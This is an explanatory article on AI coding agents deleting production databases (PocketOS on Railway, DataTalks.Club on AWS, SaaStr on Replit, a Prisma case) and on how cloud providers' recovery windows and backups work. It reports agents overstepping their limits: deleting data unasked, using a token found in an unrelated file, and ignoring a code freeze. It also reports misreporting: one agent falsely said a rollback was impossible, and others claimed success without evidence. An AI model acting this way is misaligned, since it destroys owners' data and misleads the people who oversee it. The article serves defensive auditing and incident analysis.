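# Irreversible actions by AI agents and undo safeguards in cloud infrastructure APIs

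## Deletion in the cloud and what an agent changes

Cloud providers rent out computers, disks and databases over the internet, and customers create, change and delete them by sending requests. Some of those requests now come from AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools, with little or no human review of each step. An agent with the right credentials can delete a company's database, and sometimes its backups, with a single request. Whether the data can be recovered depends on the provider's rules for deleted resources, how the request reached the provider, and where the copies were stored.

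### How people and programs operate a cloud

Most people first use a cloud provider through its dashboard, a website that usually shows a confirmation box before dangerous actions. Engineers also use a command-line tool, which takes typed commands and is easy to use in scripts. Programs create, change and delete resources directly through the cloud API. A destructive call is an API request that removes or overwrites data or infrastructure.

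Each request carries a token, a string that proves a program's right to call the API. The provider checks the token but cannot be sure what kind of caller holds it. A token's scope is the set of operations, resources and environments it may touch, and scopes vary widely. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the hosting company Railway, lists four levels there. An account token gives access to everything the user has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment inside it. The fourth, OAuth, is for outside applications to which a user grants particular permissions.

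A newer route is the MCP server, a program that offers an agent a fixed list of tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The list limits what the agent can do through the server, but an agent that also has a command line and a token can still call the API directly.

A server or database usually keeps its data on a volume, which is a virtual disk. A snapshot is a copy of a volume or database at one moment, and a backup is any copy kept for restoring data. A snapshot can serve as a backup, but a poor one if the request that deletes the volume also deletes the snapshot. An isolated backup is a copy that cannot be deleted with the credentials that can delete the original. Some providers also offer deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider's API reject requests to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off.

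Companies commonly run at least two copies of a system. Production serves real users, and staging is where engineers try changes first. The two run much the same software and accept the same commands, and sometimes the only way to tell them apart is by a host name or an identifier.

### From the request to the erased disk

Cloud providers often destroy a resource's data months after the resource is deleted. A Google Cloud document last updated in May 2024 describes the steps from deletion to destruction, with the most detail on deleted projects. A project is Google's container for related servers, databases and storage.

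When the owner shuts the project down, Google's systems look up the project's number and send a suspension signal to every product that holds something under it. Compute Engine, which runs virtual servers, suspends its operations for the project, and the project's tables in Bigtable, a database service, enter an internal recovery period of up to 30 days. All the data still exists at this point, but as Google Cloud describes the step elsewhere, it is marked as deleted, is inaccessible and no longer appears in the customer's interface.

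A soft delete hides or detaches a resource but keeps its data for a set period. The recovery window is the time during which the customer or the provider can still restore the resource. It ends with a purge, after which the provider offers no restore.

When the recovery period ends, a second signal starts what Google calls logical deletion, and Google waits for each product to acknowledge it. Most products then mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. Bigtable keeps deleted entries inside one very large table and clears them in scheduled rounds, because rewriting the table takes a lot of resources. Removing data from the live systems generally takes about two months, which allows time for two major rounds.

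Backups last longer because Google stores them as large combined snapshots that expire on daily, weekly and monthly cycles. Google commits to completing the whole deletion process within about 180 days of the request. When a drive is retired, staff check that it has been overwritten with zeros, and they crush or shred any drive they cannot erase.

Google's file storage service, Cloud Storage, keeps files encrypted on disk, so Google can delete the encryption key first and erase the disk blocks later. Deleting the key immediately makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, including copies in old backups.

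The figures in this timetable are mostly upper limits, and some of the later stages may begin immediately after the request, so the timetable is not a safety margin. Google keeps its backup systems for its own recovery from a catastrophe, and the document describes no way for a customer to have a deleted database restored from them. Once the database is purged, the customer has therefore lost it, even if the data remains on Google's systems for months.

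### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

Whether an action can be undone has more than two possible answers, and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) gives definitions precise enough to use. The paper covers agents whose users change the instructions partway through a task, and it divides an agent's state in two. The epistemic state is the agent's context, which holds the instructions, tool outputs and reasoning so far. Because this is only data, it can always be cut back to an earlier point. The world state is what the agent's actions have changed outside the context, and only part of it can be restored. If an agent deletes a database, a developer can rewind the conversation to before the deletion, but this only removes every trace of the deletion from the context and does not bring the database back.

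The paper then sorts actions by their effect on the world. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the change that action *a* makes to the world, the circle means that the change on the right happens first, and id is the change that alters nothing. Carrying out *a* and then its inverse leaves everything as it was before. Deleting a file from Cloud Storage fits the definition while soft delete applies. Google launched soft delete in March 2024 for all buckets (the containers that hold the files), with seven days of protection by default, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*.

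A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can leave the world in an acceptable state. In the cloud, that later action is usually a restore from an older copy. In January 2017 GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its main database, and its engineers rebuilt it from a snapshot about six hours old. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss of those six hours of changes affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

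An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Zhai and colleagues give the example of deleting unique data without a backup. Destroying the only encryption key to a set of files is even worse, because every backup encrypted with that key also becomes unreadable. In practice, a change to data is irreversible if nobody with access to the system can fully restore the earlier state. By that test, GitLab irreversibly lost six hours' work, although the deletion as a whole was compensable.

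The paper's remaining class, "idempotent", is for actions that don't change the world, such as reading a file. But its formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many deletions also meet this requirement, so the verbal definition is safer to use.

The paper also treats creating and deleting a file as inverses of each other. This is true in only one direction, because creating a file does not bring back the contents of a deleted one.

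In the cloud, whether a deletion can be undone also depends on when someone tries to undo it and how it was made. A Cloud Storage deletion that is reversible on day six is irreversible on day eight if no other copy exists. Railway used to give customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but no way to undo one made through the API. The company changed the API after an agent deleted the production volume of a customer, PocketOS, in 2026.

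The scheme derives from the saga, a database pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into a series of steps, each with a compensating step. Zhai and colleagues also argue that the available actions set a limit that a better model or planner cannot remove. If an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, nothing it does afterwards can fully satisfy the user. The remedy has to come from the tools, through an API with a way to compensate, actions that are reversible by default, or a workflow that puts the irreversible step last.

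The proof does little more than unpack the definitions, and the experiments used simulated tools for tasks like booking venues and sending proposals. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since the argument applies to a deleted volume without any experiment. The paper's summary measure, the reversibility ratio, is less useful here. It is the share of an agent's available tools that are read-only or reversible, so an agent with nineteen such tools and one that purges volumes still scores 0.95.

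### The person, the script and the agent as callers

A person deleted GitLab's database. Replication between the primary server and its standby had broken down, and engineers had spent some time trying to restart it. One of them then tried to empty the standby's data directory but emptied the primary's instead. The two machines' addresses were identical except that one began with db1 and the other with db2. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but about 300 GB had already gone. GitLab found that it had no nightly database backups. The backup program had been failing because of a version mismatch, and the mail system had rejected the warnings.

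Five years later, a script did something similar at Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira. One team asked another to delete an obsolete app from customers' sites, but gave it the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to. The script removed 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

Atlassian (2022) explains why its checks missed the error. Reviewers checked which part of the API the script called, and how, but not the identifiers. Testing in staging could not have caught the problem because those identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites used a correct list and went well. The script also had one mode that marked data for deletion and another that deleted it permanently, and Atlassian admitted in a statement in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022)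 that the script ran in the wrong mode.

Atlassian restored the sites, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days. Engineers distinguish between how fresh the restored data is (the recovery point) and how long the restoration takes (the recovery time). Atlassian met its recovery point target but missed its recovery time target. Restoration was difficult partly because Atlassian's first method gave each site new identifiers, while many other systems had stored the old ones.

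Picking the wrong target, or permanently deleting what should have gone to a recycle bin, can therefore happen without an agent. An agent changes who composes the call and when. A person writes a script in advance, so a reviewer can read it, whereas an agent composes its calls as it works, from its own interpretation of the task and faster than a person would. Abdelwahab argues that this interpretation can drift until deletion seems like a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He gives no figures, and Railway had an obvious interest in how readers understood the PocketOS deletion, but several research groups have measured parts of what he describes.

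One change is that an agent may use any credential within reach. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated reported agent incidents offline and paired each with a control that lacked only the cause blamed for the incident. One replication was based on a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. Agents built on five current models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but did so in none of the 30 control sessions.

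Another part is guessing what a name or a connection refers to. In a second replication, agents had to fix a bug in a repository whose tests ran against the production database. A conscientious programmer would run the tests, but here that wiped live data. The agents wiped it in about half of the sessions, while no rows were lost in the 15 sessions with a temporary database.

Across all the replications, models repeated the original agent's mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. When the blamed cause was removed, the rate never exceeded 1%. The situations were built around a known trap, so these rates do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, only that the trap is enough to cause the mistake without an attacker. Wang and colleagues also found that a warning after each tool output reduced the harm for all five models if it named both the hazard and its consequence.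 A note that gave only the fact left most of the harm in place, which suggests that the models often had the relevant information but did not draw the conclusion.

Agents also have to guess what they are authorised to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless chores, such as tidying a folder where the only copy of some production credentials sat among unneeded files. In the paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never exceeded its authorisation when the prompt spelled it out, but did so 17.1% of the time when the prompt did not.

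The software around the model affected the results more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent product ran it. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The researchers had again selected the scenarios because a careless agent would fail them.

Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) give this some support in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They searched 16,586 problem reports on GitHub about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, 134 of which involved destructive operations. Agents that could not finish a task often changed the environment, suppressed the error or claimed success without evidence, when they should have halted. Because the reports come from users with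 complaints, they are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur.

Agents also differ less from people than Abdelwahab suggests. GitLab's engineer wiped the primary server while trying to get past a series of earlier failures, which is the habit Abdelwahab attributes to agents.

An agent named in a headline is not always to blame. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find, corrected 76 of them and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of the two, an AI agent had supposedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause.

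## What agents have deleted, and why some of the data came back

The deletion at PocketOS is the best documented case of an agent destroying live data, because both the customer and the provider published accounts of it. The accounts identify the same request as the cause, but they differ on much else, including how long the recovery took.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in its staging environment on what the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, calls a routine task. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that can run commands by itself, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, Crane described what had happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026).

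The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which generally means that a program's login details differ from those a service expects. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes.

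The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, an operation name (`volumeDelete`) and a volume identifier. The request did not specify an environment, and the API did not require confirmation. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's count the whole process took nine seconds.

Railway confirms the main steps. Abdelwahab quotes the same request and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine, so these facts don't depend on what Crane or the agent said. Only PocketOS's side has reported the credential mismatch.

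Several reports give the wrong date for the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts it on Saturday, the day Crane published his post. Crane refers to a Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives Friday, 24 April.

The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, so PocketOS restored the newest copy he had, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was also still billing customers who had signed up during the missing three months, although their PocketOS accounts no longer existed. Crane expected that problem to take weeks to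 fix.

According to Leib, Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. He does not explain how the recovered database was combined with the bookings that PocketOS had re-entered by hand in the meantime.

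Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane's post, written before the recovery, says that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Crane has since credited Cooper with restoring the data within 30 minutes of when Cooper "found out". These accounts are compatible if the 30 minutes covers only the restoration, once the right person was handling it. A rental company with customers at the counter had to wait the whole time, most of which was spent finding out whether a copy existed.

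The accounts also differ on what happened to the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the backups were stored in the same place as the original data and destroyed with it. Abdelwahab writes that a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it, made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. Cooper mentions both kinds of backup in his statement to ABC News, but neither he nor Abdelwahab says which kind Railway restored from.

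It is unclear whether Railway recovered PocketOS's data from ordinary backups that had survived where Crane could not see them or from the off-site copy. The answer matters for judging Railway's backup design, but in either case Crane could get his data back only through Railway's staff.

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and complains that every Railway token in effect gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and also blames an old part of the API that lacked the dashboard's delayed delete. Railway's later change to the API also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

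### The agent's "confession"

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the conversation so far. That conversation already included the deletion request, the loss of the database and the owner's unhappiness, so the model would probably write something contrite about guessing and not checking, whatever had caused the request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises readers to treat the details cautiously, since some come from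 the chatbot.

The confession is more useful for the instructions it quotes, since anyone with the configuration can check those. One rule prohibits destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git tracks changes to source code, and deleting a volume at a cloud provider is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did, although a sensible reader would have extended it. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own project rules. He concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that enforcement has to sit in the API and the token system. The incident supports his conclusion even if the confession is worthless, because the instructions were in place and the request still went through.

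### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its snapshots, and there too the provider had a copy that the customer couldn't see. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from the course platform. Grigorev (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and blames himself.

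The tool involved was Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. When someone runs it, it compares the description with that file and sends the cloud provider the requests needed to make the resources match the description. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists, so it can remove a few test servers or all of a company's infrastructure, depending on which state file is in the folder.

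Alexey Grigorev wanted to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

On the night of 26 February, Grigorev started the work on a new computer, having left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that record of the existing system, Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

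He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

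That seemed logical to Grigorev, and it would have been roughly right before the files changed places. The command deleted the database, the private network around it, the servers that ran the platform, and the load balancers that distributed traffic among them. His timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, a Terraform option that skips the usual confirmation prompt. A prompt might have helped if he had read the list of resources above it. Anyone who approved the command from its wording alone would have made the same mistake as Atlassian's reviewers, who checked their script in 2022 but not its identifiers.

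Grigorev then looked for his snapshots. The event log showed that AWS had made one at 2 a.m. that day, but the console listed no snapshots and the log entry didn't link to one. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got an answer in roughly 40 minutes. Support staff told him that the API request was to delete the database and all its snapshots. They had also found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see.

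Restoring it still took a phone call of up to an hour, an escalation to an internal team and most of the next day. The snapshot appeared in his console about 24 hours after the deletion. In the restored database, the table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev doesn't say why AWS still had that snapshot, and he had no advance promise that it would. While he waited, he was working out how to continue the course then in progress, and he expected to lose the records of older courses for good. He no longer lets agents run Terraform. He reads each plan himself and types the destructive commands by hand, so he loses some of the time the agent saved. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, notes that Claude Code has settings that make it ask permission first, and that some programmers prefer to let it decide more on its own because that is faster.

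### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a website where an agent writes and runs the user's software. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a media and events business for software founders. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands against live business data anyway.

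The agent could do this because it had direct access to the production database during development. SaaStr accepts part of the blame, having never imagined that the preview and development versions of the application would share a database. Because they did, telling the agent to work only on the development copy could not have protected the live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he said this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data, but says he did so manually.

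Wrongly telling an owner that deleted data can't be restored is a separate failure from deleting it, and may cost the owner more. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, but someone who believes that every copy is gone may rebuild from scratch or let a recovery window run out. The model may have generated its statement about recovery without checking, as it may have done when explaining why it deleted the data.

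Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". According to Fortune, the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. Separating the databases would have mattered most here, because it puts the live data out of the session's reach.

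### Prisma's comparison command

Prisma is a toolkit that programmers use to define and change the structure of a database. In late July 2026, a developer connected a coding agent to the live database of a personal web project, hosted by the company Supabase, and gave it permission to run commands and repair problems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. That identification comes from the developer's Reddit post, and the entry says the agent "reportedly" caused the incident.

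The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Despite its name, it can change a database, because Prisma can work out what the structure should be by replaying the project's migrations, the files that record each past change to the structure, in a second database called the shadow database.

Will Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because that database is supposed to be disposable. Prisma normally creates one automatically, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the developer has to supply an address. In this case, the agent supplied the address of the production database. Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding its structure from an outdated set of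 migrations.

The Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes an incident that affected all 22 tables in a database. The losses included users, reviews, likes, 21 saved comparisons and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never contained them. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other surviving copies, but had to rebuild part of the site and refill the database.

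Madden argues that deletions like this are failures of tools, not agents, since a tool that silently erases whatever address it receives will sooner or later receive the wrong one. The argument is persuasive in this case because, although Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both databases, a person in a hurry could have made the same mistake. It is less persuasive for PocketOS, where the agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Madden is also promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database or reset command, and he concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from connecting to the database directly.

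The case also shows the limits of screening commands by name. Prisma had already changed its older software to block the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. But a filter for words such as "delete", "drop" or "reset" would not flag `prisma migrate diff`, which was destructive here because of the address supplied with it.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The AWS incident of December 2025 is harder to assess because Amazon rejects the reported account. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that a system customers use to explore their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

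Amazon responded with a public correction. It said that the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It attributed the problem to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

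These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. In its correction, Amazon did not deny that Kiro was in use or that it chose to delete the environment. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's sources similarly said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and that the changes did not require a second person's approval.

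The dispute is therefore mostly about which cause to blame. As Amazon says, a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but the correction does not address whether a person would have chosen to. The lost season at the Swedish broadcaster TV4 is a clearer case of wrongful blame. Amazon's remedy was to introduce mandatory peer review for access to production, which works the same way whether an agent or an engineer makes the bad decision.

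Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that another AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon replied that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later correction, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies are consistent only if the earlier incident stayed within Amazon's internal systems.

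The argument resumed in March 2026 after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan writes that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the documents.

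### The cases compared

| Case | Operation | Route | Credential | Place of the backups | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | `volumeDelete` on the production volume | Direct request to Railway's API | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Volume backups tied to the volume; disaster backups off-site | A three-month-old backup, then a copy held by Railway |
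| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | `terraform destroy` with the production state file | Terraform, calling AWS's API | The AWS access Grigorev used for his own work | Automated snapshots, deleted with the database | A snapshot that AWS support found |
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Destructive database commands | Replit's agent, during development | Direct access to the production database | Within Replit's service | Replit's rollback |
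| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 (disputed) | Deleting and recreating an environment | Kiro, acting for an engineer | The engineer's role, broader than intended | Not reported | No data loss reported; service interrupted for 13 hours |
| Personal project on Supabase, July 2026 | `prisma migrate diff` with the production address | Prisma, run by Claude Code | Production database address with write access | Some backups survived; location not reported | Backups, other sources and rebuilding |

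Each agent used access that was already available where it was working, although the one at PocketOS first had to find the token. The operations varied more. Two were explicit deletions, one was a comparison, and `terraform destroy` was a sensible choice until the wrong state file was in place.

In the three cases where a cloud company's copy saved the data, the owner at first had reason to believe it was gone. Railway's dashboard showed no usable backups, AWS's console listed no snapshots, and Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible. A console shows what the customer can restore, but the provider may hold more. It is therefore worth contacting the provider immediately after a deletion and keeping the agent from any further repairs until the provider has looked. Grigorev got an answer after paying for faster support, and Crane after his post had spread widely, neither of which is a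 good recovery plan.

The Supabase developer, by contrast, recovered data from copies kept elsewhere and did not depend on a provider finding the data. This recovery was the least complete of the four.

### Why these incidents give no rate

Five incidents cannot show how often agents destroy data. Calculating a rate would require the number of tasks agents carried out with access to production, which none of these reports include. The number of deletions is just as uncertain, because a company that restores a backup after an agent's mistake has little reason to announce it. The public knows about PocketOS because Crane wrote a post that millions of people saw, about the Supabase project because its owner complained on Reddit, and about Kiro because employees spoke to a newspaper.

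Published cases probably also favour dramatic failures, since a nine-second deletion with a written apology attracts more attention than an agent slowly corrupting a few records. Grigorev recovered his data only because of a snapshot he did not know existed, so the four recoveries are weak evidence that lost data usually comes back.

General claims about causes need the same caution. Madden writes that most data loss caused by agents comes from a few commands that change a database's structure, but gives no count. Of the five cases here, only the Prisma one clearly fits. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement is of little use as evidence because it has not published a comparison of changes made with and without them.

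Controlled tests, such as those by Wang and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues, do have a known number of attempts. But they rely on deliberate traps, and many of the errors they recorded did not involve deletion, so multiplying their failure rates by the number of agents in use would produce an alarming but meaningless total. They are better for comparing setups, such as the same model with and without access to a production password.

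## Which deletions each cloud platform can reverse

Crane and Grigorev lost their data before they learned what their providers could restore. Providers publish many of their rules for deleted resources, so anyone can check them before giving an agent a cloud credential. The rules vary widely even within one company. By default, AWS keeps a deleted encryption key for 30 days but does not keep a deleted disk.

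An audit starts from a list of everything the agent's credential can delete. Four questions then apply to each resource:

1. Is there a recovery window by default, or does somebody have to turn one on?
2. How long is the window, compared with the time it would take to notice the deletion and restore the data?
3. Who can shorten or skip the window, and can the agent?
4. What happens to the backups?

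The answers for each platform should assume that the agent sends the deletion request through the API or a command-line tool, because a dashboard may preselect safer options. They should count recovery by support staff only if the provider promises it.

### Disks

For years, Elastic Block Store (EBS), the AWS service that provides volumes, could not restore a deleted volume. According to AWS's *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, the owner could only create a new volume from a snapshot, if one existed.

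In November 2025, AWS extended its Recycle Bin, which already covered snapshots and machine images, to volumes. A restored volume keeps its tags, permissions and encryption status. It also runs at full speed immediately, without waiting for data to download from a snapshot, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025).

AWS's Recycle Bin does nothing until someone creates a retention rule. If no rule matches a volume when the delete request arrives, AWS deletes the volume permanently. *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, part of the user guide for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists this and the following conditions. A rule applies to one type of resource in one Region (geographic area), so a company with volumes in two Regions needs two rules. The first rule of its type in a Region may take some time to become active, so it is worth testing the rule before an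 agent starts work.

Nobody can manually purge a volume from the bin, so an agent that deletes a volume cannot then purge it. But unless the company has locked the rules, anyone who can edit them can shorten how long volumes deleted later stay in the bin. Rules can also include or exclude volumes by tag, so permission to change tags may be enough to remove a volume's protection. An auditor could easily overlook that permission because tagging looks harmless.

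AWS sends its `deleteVolume` event when a volume is permanently deleted from the Recycle Bin, not when it enters. A company that uses the event as an alarm will therefore learn of the deletion too late to recover the volume.

The bin also protects only against deletion of the volume itself. If an agent erases the files on a volume but leaves the volume in place, the owner needs a snapshot to recover them. An auditor should assume that deleting a single disk on Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure is final unless a snapshot or another backup exists.

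### Managed databases

With a managed database, the provider runs the database software and usually takes the backups. Deleting the database often deletes those backups too, which customers may not expect.

AWS's Relational Database Service (RDS) has automated backups, which AWS makes on a schedule, and manual snapshots, which the customer requests. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, manual snapshots remain when the customer deletes the database. AWS deletes automated backups in the same Region unless the customer chooses to keep them. Either way, it keeps copies already replicated to another Region.

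AWS's explanations conflict on whether automated backups survive the deletion of an RDS database. An AWS support article says without qualification that RDS keeps them for their configured period. The API description reproduced in paws' *Delete Db Instance*, a reference for the R programming language, says that all automated backups are deleted with the database. The support article is right only if the request includes the option to keep the backups, so a careful script sets that option explicitly. It is safer to assume that an agent will leave it out.

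The request must also either name a final snapshot for AWS to take or tell AWS to skip it. If an agent skips the snapshot and also deletes the automated backups, the owner has no backup newer than the last manual snapshot. Even if AWS retains the automated backups, a second request can still delete them, and AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* gives a single command for doing so.

Deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the AWS console. AWS doesn't mention this default for databases created through the API, which is how an agent would create one. Turning the protection off takes one extra request and doesn't interrupt the database.

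AWS tells customers who delete a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". The recovery of Grigorev's database was therefore less a matter of luck than it seemed, but AWS doesn't guarantee the same result for other deletions.

Google's equivalent service, Cloud SQL, deletes both automated and on-demand backups along with the database. The console selects the option to take a final backup by default, so someone who uses it will probably keep a copy of the data. The command-line and API examples in Google Cloud's *Delete instances* include only the name of the database and its project, and an agent that copies them may delete the database without taking a final backup.

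Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* describes two settings that can close this gap. One keeps existing backups after the database is deleted. The other makes Cloud SQL take a final backup at every deletion, even if the delete request doesn't specify one, and keep it for 30 days by default. An organisation can also require final backups for all its databases. With Google's standard backup option, however, the remaining backups are stored in the same project as the deleted database, and anyone with the right permission can permanently delete them.

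Google customers who forgot the final backup can also ask support to recover the database within four days. A successful recovery restores its settings, network addresses and backups. This may be possible because Google takes up to four days to remove the underlying resources. But Google writes in its backup overview that without a final backup "no data recovery is possible", so an auditor shouldn't count on this recovery.

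The recovery periods might be too short. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, a user named xingl724 asked Google's forum for help after both periods had passed. People usually notice a missing production database within minutes, but they may not notice a missing archive or monthly reporting database for weeks.

### Files in object storage

Google's soft delete feature lets customers restore stored files for seven days after deletion, and it is on by default. With AWS's Simple Storage Service (S3), customers can restore deleted files only if they had already turned on versioning, which keeps older copies of each file.

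With versioning on, S3 responds to an ordinary delete request by hiding the file behind a placeholder called a delete marker and keeping the earlier version. S3 also keeps the earlier version when a file is overwritten, as AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains. These versions last until a person, a program or a clean-up rule removes them.

In Amazon S3, a delete request that names a particular version is permanent, according to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*. Only the bucket's owner and authorised users can send one. Versioning therefore protects against an agent that deletes a file, unless the agent has permission to delete versions and deletes those too. Versioning also can't restore versions that were never made, and anyone with the right permission can suspend it, after which S3 stops accumulating new versions.

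Google's soft delete is stricter because nobody can permanently delete a file during its window. Customers can set the window to between 7 and 90 days, or to zero to switch the feature off. Changing it requires the `storage.buckets.update` permission, according to Google Cloud's instructions for managing soft delete.

Turning soft delete off affects only later deletions, so files an agent has already deleted keep the protection they had. But if the agent turns soft delete off first, waits for the change to take effect, which can take about 30 seconds, and then deletes the files, they can't be recovered. An agent could do this just to cut a storage bill, since soft-deleted files still cost money.

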